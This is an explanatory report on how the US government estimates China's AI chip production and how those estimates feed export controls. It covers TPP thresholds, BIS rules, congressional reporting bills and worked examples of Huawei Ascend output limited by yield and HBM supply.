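# How the US government assesses China's AI chip manufacturing, and how the assessments shape export controls

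## What is an AI chip made of, and what is an export control?

The United States restricts China's access to advanced AI chips (the processors that train and run AI models) and to the machines that make them. How well these restrictions work depends partly on how many good AI chips Chinese firms can make in China. Several parts of the US government try to estimate that number, and officials have used the estimates to argue for tighter controls and sometimes for looser ones. Both the estimates and the rules use technical terms, most of which come from chip manufacturing.

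### From design to finished chip

An AI chip does enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, because training or running a model consists mostly of those. The H100, designed by the American company Nvidia, is a single piece of silicon with about 80 billion transistors (the tiny switches that do the calculating), according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Launches Hopper H100, World's Largest AI And Compute Accelerator*. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. TSMC is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other companies' designs.

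Engineers design a chip in software, where they describe the circuit, simulate it, and produce a file that specifies the geometry of every layer. The main Chinese designers of AI chips are Huawei, with its Ascend series, and Cambricon. Both appear in the *China AI Power Report Act* (2025), a bill that three members of the US House of Representatives introduced in November 2025. It would require the Commerce Department to report every year on China's AI industry. The bill's list of companies is a reasonably good guide to the Chinese supply chain and includes all the Chinese firms named below.

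The foundry then makes chips from the file. It starts with a wafer, a polished silicon disc usually 300 millimetres across. Machines deposit a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive layer and project a pattern onto it through a mask (lithography). An etching machine removes material where the pattern leaves it exposed. Other machines implant ions to change how the silicon conducts electricity, polish the surface flat, clean it and check for defects. The plant repeats this cycle layer by layer, which takes months for a wafer of advanced chips. China's leading foundry for logic chips, which calculate rather than store data, is SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation).

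Each of these steps uses its own type of machine, and a country that cannot buy a machine has to build it. The Chinese companies NAURA and AMEC are best known for etching and deposition equipment. SMEE (Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment) works on lithography, and SiCarrier is a newer toolmaker in Shenzhen. Chinese-made machines can contain foreign parts. The House bill would have the Commerce Department count Chinese tools and trace the foreign lasers, optical systems and precision motion stages inside them.

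After the last layer, a machine cuts the wafer into rectangles called dies. A packaging plant mounts the working dies on a base that connects them to the rest of the system, and in most advanced AI chips it places high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, right beside the processor. HBM is a stack of memory dies that can move a lot of data very quickly over a very short distance. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a cloud vendor's summary of the datasheet, lists the H100 with 80 gigabytes of HBM that it can read at 3,350 gigabytes a second. Some foundries do their own packaging; otherwise the work goes to a specialist called an OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test company).

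China's two large memory makers are CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies) and YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies). CXMT makes DRAM, the working memory of a computer, and HBM is a form of DRAM. YMTC is best known for flash memory, which is used for storage. A Chinese AI chip therefore depends on at least two kinds of plant, one for the processor and one for the memory, unless the memory comes from abroad.

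### Nodes, yield, and the gap between capacity and output

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process, called a process node, with a length in nanometres, such as 14 nm, 7 nm or 5 nm. The length no longer corresponds to any particular part of the transistor, but a smaller number still means a newer generation that packs transistors more tightly. TSMC makes the H100 on a process called 4N.

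US regulators also use a node's transistor density to help identify restricted chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, wanted foundries to be able to tell whether a customer's design might be a restricted AI chip even if the customer was dishonest. Its rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave foundries a rough way to estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre by the die's area. With a density of 100 million per square millimetre (a round figure for illustration), a die of 300 square millimetres could hold 30 billion transistors. Under the rule, a foundry or approved packager that could attest to a total below 30 billion for the packaged chip avoided the presumption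 that it was handling a restricted chip. BIS acknowledged that the method can considerably overstate the true count. In November 2026 it narrowed the ways to avoid the presumption for chips from designers it has not approved or authorised, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

A designer limited to an older node can partly compensate with a bigger die, or with several dies in one package, but both approaches use more silicon per chip. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, so it can hold at most 88 dies of 800 square millimetres, and fewer in practice because rectangles do not tile a circle. A bigger die is also more likely to contain a defect.

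Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. It varies with the process, the design and the plant's experience, and companies rarely publish it. If 30 of the 60 dies on a wafer work, the yield is 50 per cent, and the plant has still paid to make the other 30.

Yield is one of the reasons why capacity, what a plant could make in a period, differs so much from output, what it did make. Take an invented plant with capacity for 10,000 wafers a month and room for 60 AI dies on each. On paper that is 600,000 dies. Now suppose the plant actually runs 8,000 wafers, a quarter of them carry AI dies (the rest are phone processors, say), and the yield is 50 per cent:

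8,000 × 1/4 × 60 × 1/2 = 60,000 working dies

Those dies make 30,000 chips if the design joins two in each package, packaging ruins none, and there is enough memory for all the chips. One headline could therefore report 600,000 dies and another 30,000 chips, and both would be true of this plant. The House bill would require separate figures for monthly capacity at each advanced node, the percentage of that capacity that goes to AI chips, and yield.

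### One number for a chip's power

A count of chips says little unless one knows how good the chips are. BIS measures this with total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts this as two operations. Datasheet figures already include this doubling, so in practice TPP is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the inputs. If the chip supports several bit lengths, the highest result counts. In BIS's example, a chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 4,800, which is also the threshold for the most tightly controlled class of chips.

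OpenZeka's *NVIDIA H100 Tensor Core GPU* lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second for the H100. This figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in the data. According to NVIDIA's datasheet, speeds are half as high without it. BIS counts only the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations a second, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, a little over three times the threshold. With 8-bit numbers, the H100 does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the TPP is the same.

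A designer could try to stay under 4,800 by making smaller chips and letting the customer buy more of them. BIS therefore also measures performance density, which is TPP divided by the die's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is in the same top class if its performance density reaches 5.92.

TPP measures only a chip's theoretical peak performance. A processor does no arithmetic while it waits for data, so two chips with equal TPP can perform quite differently if one has slower memory, weaker connections to neighbouring chips or worse software. BIS partly accounted for this when it relaxed its policy on some sales to China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which required a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second as well as a TPP below 21,000. Comparisons of Chinese and American output that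 use only TPP also leave out these differences.

One advantage of TPP is that it can be added up across chips, so it can also be applied to whole data centres. A BIS rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP for the computing power that data centres provide to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other places (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). By the arithmetic above, that is about 758 H100s.

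### What an export control does

An export control is a legal requirement to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The relevant US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS administers. They cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. Whether a deal needs permission depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with a code. Code 3A090 covers AI chips, as well as HBM on its own if its bandwidth relative to its size is above a certain level. Memory already packaged with a processor counts as part of the chip.

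BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power over a network did not fall under the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips in a foreign data centre that it could not have imported without permission. BIS's data-centre threshold of November 2026 is meant to narrow that gap.

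An exporter applies for permission, called a licence, and BIS and other agencies decide whether to grant it. Their review policy matters at least as much as the requirement to apply. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant can show why they should approve, whereas case-by-case review has no presumed outcome. In January 2026 BIS moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200, and of chips of similar or lower performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, subject to a list of conditions. The chips still needed a licence. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year as a result, since companies are more likely to apply when they have some chance of success.

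The same rule of November 2026 also replaced a worldwide licence requirement for AI chips with narrower ones, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. These still cover China, along with Brazil, the United Arab Emirates and several countries in Southeast Asia.

Some controls apply to particular buyers. The Entity List names foreign companies, research institutes and other parties that the US government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities against US national security or foreign policy interests. Anyone who wants to supply a listed party needs a licence for the items specified in that party's entry, which can include items that other Chinese buyers can get without one. Under BIS's regulations, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, with the Treasury where appropriate, generally decides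 on additions and removals. Huawei and SMIC are both on the list. In December 2024 BIS added 140 more entities involved in developing or producing advanced chips, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

A listing does not automatically extend to a company's subsidiaries. In September 2025, BIS wrote a rule to cover affiliates at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended it for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

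The foreign direct product rule can extend US export controls to goods made abroad, including those of a Taiwanese foundry or a Dutch toolmaker. Under *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the relevant part of the EAR, a foreign-made item can fall under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant in which an essential piece of equipment is such a product. The rule has several versions, each of which adds conditions about the item and about its destination, buyer or use. An item that meets these conditions does not always need a licence; the exporter still has to consider what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what it will be used for.

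US export controls can apply to chips that never enter the United States. If a Chinese company designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan, the shipment to China falls under much the same US rules as one from California, provided the chip is powerful enough and the foundry uses machines built on the specified US technology. A Chinese designer that cannot get a licence for a foreign foundry's work has to find a foundry in China, which is a large part of why SMIC's production matters so much.

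The controls cover both finished AI chips and the means of making them. BIS published a rule on each on the same day in October 2023. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers chips, and *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) covers chipmaking equipment. Assessments of Chinese manufacturing matter to both. If Chinese plants can make only a few good AI chips, imported chips are worth more to Chinese buyers, as are machines that would help SMIC make more. If the plants can make many, blocking chip exports deprives China of less, and officials have to ask whether the equipment controls came too late, failed to stop some shipments, or targeted the wrong machines.

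## Who in the US government assesses China's chipmaking?

Several parts of the US government assess China's AI chip manufacturing, but no single office is responsible for counting the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes estimates because its rules depend on them, while the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department follow Chinese chipmaking as part of their wider work on China. Three bodies that serve Congress also write about the subject, mostly from public information. BIS and the intelligence agencies seldom publish their estimates, so outsiders usually learn a number when an official mentions it at a hearing.

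### BIS and its budget

BIS learns much about Chinese chip plants from its ordinary work. Licence applications show which American tools, parts and software Chinese companies want to buy, and enforcement cases show some of what they obtained without permission. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee about two such cases, a $252 million settlement with the toolmaker Applied Materials over illegal transshipment of chipmaking equipment and a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems over illegal exports of chip-design software. An analyst who knows what machines a plant has can start to work out what it can make. BIS can also compel American companies, but not SMIC, to answer surveys about their supply chains.

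BIS publishes explanations with its rules, and its officials testify to Congress. At one hearing, Kessler disclosed a figure of at most 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025. Figures disclosed at hearings rarely come with the underlying calculations, so outsiders can't check which yield or die size they are based on.

The bureau is small. Its enforcement unit had 299 positions in fiscal 2026, and only 25 of its officials were stationed overseas. For fiscal 2027 the administration asked Congress for 669 positions and 65 overseas officials, and for an increase in the unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million. Legis1, a congressional news service, puts the requested increase for the whole bureau at $215 million, which would bring its budget to $450 million.

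Very little of that money is for analysis. The part of BIS that handles licences would get $11.7 million, about 5 per cent of the increase, and 38 positions for engineers and other technical experts. It would get $20 million for the investigations that lead to tariffs. Kessler said the new experts would do the technical assessments and licensing determinations that enforcement cases depend on. They could presumably also judge whether a claimed yield is believable, but Kessler did not ask for staff to estimate foreign production.

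### What Congress asked the intelligence agencies to report

The Director of National Intelligence coordinates the CIA, the National Security Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and more than a dozen other organisations. These agencies can draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and human sources. The Commerce Department is not a member of this group, so its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) depends on what the agencies choose to share.

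Congress first asked the Director for a one-off assessment, due within 180 days, of trends in AI, chips and their supply chains. The text is in ETO AGORA's *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, Division W, Title V, Section 604*, an entry in Georgetown University's archive of AI laws. The assessment had to cover allies' export controls, the world's dependence on Taiwan, and computing power, but Congress did not ask specifically about Chinese output.

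Two years later Congress asked about China directly, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2023. Under ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6505*, the Director had to consult the Secretary of Commerce and send Congress a yearly assessment of how competitive Chinese chip producers were becoming. Each assessment had to cover seven matters:

- China's progress towards self-sufficiency in chips, including firms able to compete worldwide in AI and several other fields
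- its progress in developing, or getting from abroad, the intellectual property needed for leading-edge chips, including design software
- what Chinese firms were doing to produce chips more advanced than "legacy" ones, and any diversion of goods to evade export controls
- stockpiles of chipmaking tools, wafers and materials
- the market share of each Chinese manufacturer at each process node, and how it had changed over the year
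- Chinese recruitment of engineers and managers from foreign chip companies
- the ability of China's workforce to design and make the more advanced chips and the equipment for them

Legacy logic chips are, roughly, those made on 28 nm or older processes, so the law focused on the newer processes that AI chips need. But it did not require a count of AI chips, so the Director could have covered all seven items without estimating how many processors Huawei received in a year.

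President Biden signed the act on 23 December 2022. The first assessment was due within 60 days, by 21 February 2023, and the others "annually thereafter for 3 years". The requirement ended with the fourth assessment, due in February 2026.

The law called for an unclassified assessment with a classified annex, but it did not require publication. Section 6505 required the Director to send the assessments to fifteen congressional committees and the Secretary of Commerce. Congress wanted the Commerce copy to inform the department's subsidies for American chip plants, "among other activities". Export controls could be one of those activities, but the law did not specify this.

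A legal duty to report also does not guarantee that the report will arrive on time. Section 6503 of the same 2023 law required the Director to set up a working group on China's economic and technological capabilities. A year later, ETO AGORA's *FY2024 NDAA, Section 7511* required a briefing to Congress on when the Director expected to set up the group and when its first assessment would arrive, which suggests that the group did not yet exist.

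### An intelligence office inside Commerce

Section 606 of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would require the Director of National Intelligence to try to reach an agreement with the Secretary of Commerce to open an "Intelligence Community Counterintelligence Office" at the Commerce Department's headquarters. The Director would appoint an intelligence officer to run it for three years, and the Secretary would appoint a deputy from Commerce.

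The office would do counterintelligence, which normally means protecting against foreign spies. It would also request intelligence the Secretary needs and pass finished reports to Commerce officials. In addition, it would arrange for Commerce's specialists, including those without security clearances, to share what they know with the intelligence agencies. That could matter quite a lot for chip estimates, because an engineer who reads licence applications all day may notice something an intelligence analyst might miss, such as a claimed production rate that is impossible with the tools a plant has.

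The Director would have until 1 January 2028 to try to establish the office. The bill would also abolish a report on how the intelligence agencies and Commerce work together against foreign commercial threats. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes the reports on the bill's repeal list as unnecessary, outdated or duplicative.

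Section 709 of the bill goes further by requiring the Director to give the President and the intelligence committees a written assessment of the risks at least 90 days before Commerce grants a licence to export AI chips or chipmaking tools. Its literal wording covers every such licence, including those that companies seek under the relaxed H200 policy. The assessments would address the consequences of a sale rather than Chinese production itself, but it would be hard to judge what a shipment of H200s would add without some idea of what China can make for itself.

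The Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) announced in May that it had passed the bill by 14 votes to 3. Congress enacted the intelligence bill for each fiscal year from 2023 to 2026 as part of the much larger defence authorisation act, so this bill's prospects probably depend on the defence act too.

### The Defense Department and the bodies that serve Congress

The Defense Department (which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025) sends Congress a yearly report on China's armed forces and publishes an unclassified version. The report covers many military topics, from missiles to budgets, so chip production is at most a small part of it. The department influences chip policy mainly through its seat on the committee that decides on Entity List additions and its role in reviewing export licences. It also keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies. It can use the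 Defense Intelligence Agency's largely classified work for all of these tasks.

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000. Congressional leaders of both parties choose its twelve members, who hold public hearings and publish an annual report with recommendations for new laws. The report covers chips alongside trade, Taiwan and the military uses of Chinese AI. Because the commission exists to advise Congress on the risks of the relationship with China, its reports argue for policies as well as presenting evidence.

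The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, writes background papers for lawmakers and makes no recommendations. Its *FY2027 NDAA* (2026), for instance, is a short public note that tracks the annual defence bill. The service's analysts can set out the competing estimates of Chinese output, but they do not have their own informants inside SMIC.

The Government Accountability Office audits federal agencies for Congress and publishes most of its reports. It is better placed to examine whether BIS has a sound method and enough staff than to produce its own estimate of Huawei's output.

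The government bodies that publish the most about Chinese chipmaking work largely from public sources, while those with the best access to secret information publish the least. An estimate that an official gives at a hearing can be repeated in a commission report and then in a research paper for Congress, so a figure that appears in several government documents may come from a single estimate.

### The China AI Power Report Act

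The House version of the China AI Power Report Act, introduced as H.R. 6275, would require the Commerce Department to issue its first report 180 days after enactment, then one a year for the next three years. Commerce would consult the Departments of State, Defense and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the White House science office.

It would require far more detail than section 6505 did. For each leading Chinese chip designer, Commerce would have to report how many AI chips of each type the company made in the past year, how many it will probably make in the next, and which foundries make them. The report would also give each chip's computing power, memory, die size, process node, cost and assumed yield. It would include a measure of how well each chip runs AI models trained on another company's chips, which would partly make up for what TPP leaves out.

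For plants that make AI processors, Commerce would list the types and number of machines in use, the country each came from, and the export-control rules that applied when the plant bought it. For memory plants, it would report the most advanced generation of HBM, the number of layers in each stack, and the yield and monthly capacity. For toolmakers, it would give the yearly production of each class of machine, with its precision, speed and defect rate. It would also assess whether design software from companies such as Empyrean and Primarius can handle nodes below 7 nm and designs of more than 50 to 100 billion transistors.

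Commerce probably could not find out some of this. The defect rate of a new Chinese lithography machine, for example, may be known only to its maker and one or two customers. Besides chips, the bill's sixteen subjects include AI models, humanoid robots and China's work on technical standards. The bill would have Commerce prioritise the chips, tools and components that matter most for advanced AI, and would allow it to consult companies, national laboratories, universities and the news media. But it authorises no money for this work, and BIS already describes its enforcement staff as overburdened.

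The unclassified part would have to cover how many AI chips leading Chinese producers made in the past year, how many they are projected to make in the next year and at which foundries, and the spread of Chinese AI technology to other countries. Commerce could put the yields and the lists of machines in a classified annex.

Senators Jon Husted, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, produced a Senate version in August 2026. They would make Commerce and State jointly responsible, have them use existing intelligence work where possible, and require a briefing for Congress within 90 days of each report. Their most important change is to make the three unclassified topics subject to "protection of sources and methods".

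An earlier House bill, H.R. 5287, would give a similar task to the Defense Department. Its section *Annual report on advanced semiconductor manufacturing capabilities of China* set 1 May 2026 as the date of the first report, with another each year for five years. The department would cover both older and advanced chips, and would trace China's yearly progress in design, materials, tools, software and packaging. It would also judge whether American and allied export controls were working and recommend policy to Congress. The bill does not specifically require a number of AI chips, a yield or a projection, so the report would be broader and harder to prove wrong, but it is the only one of these measures that requires publication.

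| | Section 6505 | China AI Power Report Act, House version | China AI Power Report Act, Senate version | H.R. 5287 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Director of National Intelligence | Commerce | Commerce and State | Defense |
| Recipients | Fifteen committees and Commerce | Two committees | Seven committees, including both intelligence committees | Both armed services committees |
| Number of reports | Four | Four | Four | Six |
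| Count of AI chips | Not required | Required, unclassified | Required, unclassified if sources and methods allow | Not required |
| Order to publish | No | No | No | Yes, at least a synopsis |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 6275 in January 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act*, 2026). In June the bill's lead sponsor, James Moylan of Guam, filed an amendment that would add its text to the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The House Rules Committee decides which amendments reach the floor, so filing one does not guarantee a vote.

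*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October. In early December, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three other bills to the final package, which they expected to release within days: the AI Overwatch Act, on chip sales; the Chip Security Act, on chip tracking; and the Match Act, on sales of chipmaking tools. The China AI Power Report Act was not one of the three.

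### What a yearly report would add, and what it would reveal

The China AI Power Report Act would probably help most by letting people check the government's forecasts. Each report would contain an estimate for the past year and a projection for the next, so four reports would allow three comparisons between a projection and the later estimate. Commerce could still get both wrong in the same direction, but a large revision would be visible, and Commerce would have to explain it to the committees. Requiring capacity, yield and finished chips in the same report would also make it harder to present a plant's theoretical capacity as its output.

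If Congress passed the AI Overwatch Act, it would review exports of advanced AI chips and could use the figures itself. Lawmakers would be judging sales that Commerce supports, and without a regular report they would depend largely on whatever numbers Commerce provided with each sale.

The House version would only partly solve this problem, because Commerce would still write the report. One of the sixteen subjects is how well US export controls work, so the department would be assessing its own rules. An administration that wanted to sell more chips would have a reason to favour a high estimate of Chinese output, and one that wanted to defend its controls might prefer a low one. The Director of National Intelligence neither writes the rules nor issues the licences. That is an argument for a new version of section 6505 that adds a chip count, although intelligence agencies can come under political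 pressure too.

The Chinese government can ask SMIC how many wafers it runs, so it would learn little about its own industry from a published American estimate. It would learn quite a lot, though, about how well the US can monitor that industry. If the figure for one foundry were very accurate, Chinese security officials might start looking for the source. If it were far too low, they would learn that the US had missed some production. If China were trying to hide or exaggerate its capacity, officials could also use a yearly report to check whether the American figure had changed.

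The lists are more sensitive than the totals. A public inventory showing where each tool in a Chinese plant came from could reveal which smuggling routes investigators had found, and buyers could switch to others. A public list of the foreign parts in Chinese-made tools would show what the United States might restrict next, helping buyers decide what to stockpile. The House version would let Commerce keep both lists in the classified annex.

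National totals carry less risk to sources, and Commerce could reduce it further by publishing ranges. A range of 200,000 to 800,000 chips would protect sources fairly well, but almost any outcome would fall within it. The Senate version would also let Commerce and State leave a total out of the unclassified report if they decided that even that would endanger a source.

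## How is the output of a chip plant estimated?

No US agency has published the model it uses to estimate Chinese output, but several independent analysts have published theirs. They all do roughly the same calculation, based on a plant's monthly capacity, the share of that capacity used for AI chips, die size, yield and memory supply. The US House bill on China's AI power would require the Commerce Department to report all of these, so the agencies probably do something similar, perhaps with better data.

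The calculation begins with the number of wafers that a plant starts processing for AI chips in a year:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

Packaging yield is the share of chips that work after the packaging plant joins the dies and the memory. The formula gives the number of chips that the supply of processor dies allows. The analyst then calculates how many chips the HBM supply allows and how many the packaging plants can assemble, and takes the lowest of the three numbers.

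### A worked example

Huawei's Ascend 910C is a convenient example because analysts have published figures for nearly every input. It joins two dies of the type used in the older Ascend 910B. Each die has an area of 665.61 square millimetres, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an early-2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A common approximation for the number of whole dies of area A on a wafer of diameter d is:

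dies per wafer ≈ πd²/4A − πd/√(2A)

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300-millimetre wafer this gives 106 − 26 = 80, which is also CSIS's figure. The investment bank Morgan Stanley used 78, according to Zafar's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) cites an estimate from another bank, Mizuho, that the yield is about 30 per cent. At that yield, 24 of the 80 dies on a wafer work, which is enough for 12 chips. The official ceiling of 200,000 Huawei AI chips for 2025 would therefore take about 16,700 wafers if all of them were 910Cs, or 10,000 at a yield of 50 per cent.

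Packaging losses raise both numbers. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survived packaging, which gives the following results:

| Yield | Working dies per wafer | Finished 910Cs per wafer | Wafers for 200,000 finished chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 6 | 33,300 |
| 30% | 24 | 9 | 22,200 |
| 40% | 32 | 12 | 16,700 |
| 50% | 40 | 15 | 13,300 |
| 70% | 56 | 21 | 9,500 |

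CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm production at 20,000 wafers a month, so even at a 20 per cent yield SMIC could process the wafers for 200,000 chips in less than two months. The official figure could therefore be low even if SMIC can process many wafers. Most of the wafers may have gone to other products, memory may have run short, or the officials may have left out chips with foreign-made dies.

The formula also helps catch mistakes. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, states that 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". But 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of this size, including defective ones. The claim would fit the formula if it were millions per year.

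Analysts also have to account for timing. A capacity figure often describes the end of the year, when a growing plant is at its largest, and a wafer started in the autumn may not become a finished chip until the following year. Epoch AI, a research institute that published a detailed model of Huawei's output in 2026, treats its capacity figures as year-end rates and allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of what Huawei could make in 2026 with Chinese HBM by three-quarters.

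### The memory limit

A 910C carries 128 gigabytes of HBM in eight stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 chips. If a quarter of those chips fail in packaging and their memory is lost too, 187,500 working chips remain.

If SMIC also runs 7,000 wafers a month for Huawei's AI chips, Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025, and each wafer yields nine finished chips, that would be enough for 756,000 chips a year. The estimate is still 187,500 because the memory runs out first. Raising SMIC's yield to 50 per cent would not change the estimate, but raising the packaging yield from 75 to 80 per cent would add 12,500 chips.

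Stockpiled memory makes this harder to calculate. Epoch AI starts with about 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese firms accumulated before US controls took effect, and assumes that 80 per cent of them, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. It then subtracts the stacks Huawei had already used to make roughly 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each, and 610,000 910Cs, with eight. At a packaging yield of 80 per cent, those chips used 7.6 million stacks. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 working 910Cs. If Huawei got 70 per cent of the stockpile instead, only 1.5 million stacks would be left, enough for 150,000 chips.

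The analyst has to apply the memory limit to each chip model separately. Epoch AI thinks one version of Huawei's newer Ascend 950, the 950PR, uses a slower type of memory that is easier to get, so a shortage of HBM would not limit its production. Less public information is available about packaging capacity. Epoch AI assumes memory runs out first, and notes that its figures for Chinese-supplied production would be upper bounds if packaging or processor dies ran out sooner.

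### From chips to H100-equivalents

Analysts usually convert the chip count into the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second for 8-bit numbers. The 910C doesn't natively support that 8-bit format, so Epoch AI uses 16-bit speeds instead. TechNode lists the 910C's 16-bit speed as up to 800 trillion operations a second, compared with 989 trillion for the H100. One 910C thus has about 0.81 times the computing power of an H100, and 200,000 of them equal about 162,000 H100s. Dividing the 910C's total processing performance (TPP) of 12,800 by the H100's gives the same ratio.

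The Ascend 950DT, which has the same processor as the 950PR but faster memory, performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about half as many as an H100. Huawei could switch from the 910C to the 950DT, make 50 per cent more chips and still produce slightly less computing power. Adjusting for performance also matters in comparisons with Nvidia. According to The Wire China, Epoch AI found that Huawei made 6 per cent of the AI chips sold worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, but half that share after this adjustment.

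Like TPP, H100-equivalents measure only peak speed. CSIS cites reports that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tested the 910C and got about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running trained models, which would make 200,000 chips equal to 120,000 H100s. DeepSeek also reportedly found the Ascend chips unattractive for training. In the speed at which it can read its memory, the 910C reaches about 96 per cent of an H100, and by that measure the same 200,000 chips equal 191,000 H100s.

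Software can make an even bigger difference. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of one Nvidia system in which each processor produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) a second with one software package and 9,228 with another. Each user received text at about the same speed in both cases.

### How analysts count wafers

A plant can process only as many wafers as its scarcest type of machine allows, so counting only one type can overstate its output. CSIS's sources said that in December 2024 SMIC had enough Dutch lithography machines for 85,000 advanced wafers a month across two Shanghai plants, one mainly for 14 nm chips and the other for 7 nm and 5 nm. SMIC had planned to split production evenly, or about 42,500 wafers a month at each plant. But 7 nm production was less than half of that because SMIC lacked American machines for etching, deposition and inspection.

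Much of the public evidence on chipmaking machines comes from toolmakers' accounts and customs records. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking tools in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But toolmakers usually report sales by country, and customs records generally don't show which plant received a machine. Epoch AI found, for example, that China's share of sales at the Dutch toolmaker Besi rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. It used this as a rough sign of Chinese demand for hybrid bonders, machines that join stacked dies, but called the signal noisy. EV Group, another important supplier of bonding machines, is private and doesn't publish its finances.

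Sales records can also point to the wrong plant. According to CSIS's sources, two Chinese chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, bought American machines after telling the sellers that they would use them only for chips less advanced than 14 nm. They didn't have enough customers to use all the machines. In late 2024 they agreed to sell SMIC the equipment it wanted for its 7 nm plant, and completed the sale in early 2025. Anyone who had assigned the machines to their original buyers would have underestimated SMIC's capacity. BIS's licence files might not have helped either, because such purchases often needed no licence, according to government officials who spoke to CSIS.

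Some Chinese plants publish tenders for equipment, which can show what they plan to install and roughly when. But a tender doesn't prove delivery, and a company that expects sanctions has good reason to avoid public tenders. Satellite images can show when a building goes up and how large it is. Taylor Ogan, a venture capitalist whom CSIS quotes, pointed to Google Earth images of a Huawei research site in Shenzhen that had recently been empty land. But the images don't show how many machines are inside, and a new plant can stand half empty while its owner waits for tools.

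Even an exact wafer count would not show how many wafers carry AI chips. SMIC's advanced plants also make Huawei's phone processors, and phone sales give some idea of how many wafers those use. One of these processors, the Kirin 9020, measures 137 square millimetres according to Epoch AI, so about 459 fit on a wafer. At a 70 per cent yield, making ten million takes about 31,000 wafers. With the same wafers, SMIC could have made 280,000 finished 910C AI chips, assuming a 30 per cent yield and the loss of a quarter in packaging. SMIC also has other customers, so subtracting the phone wafers gives only a rough idea of how many are left for AI chips.

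### How analysts estimate yield

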